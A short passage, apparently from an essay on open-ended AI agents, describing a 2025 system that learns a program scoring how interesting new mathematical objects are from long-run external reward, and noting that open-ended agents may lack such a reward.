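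The judge could also learn from results instead of opinions. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that explores mathematics using a small program to score how interesting each new mathematical object is. The system searches for the program whose choices lead to the most external reward over the long run. Such a program could come to favour objects that no mathematician would have picked. But this approach needs an external reward to learn from, and an agent in an open-ended world may not have one.
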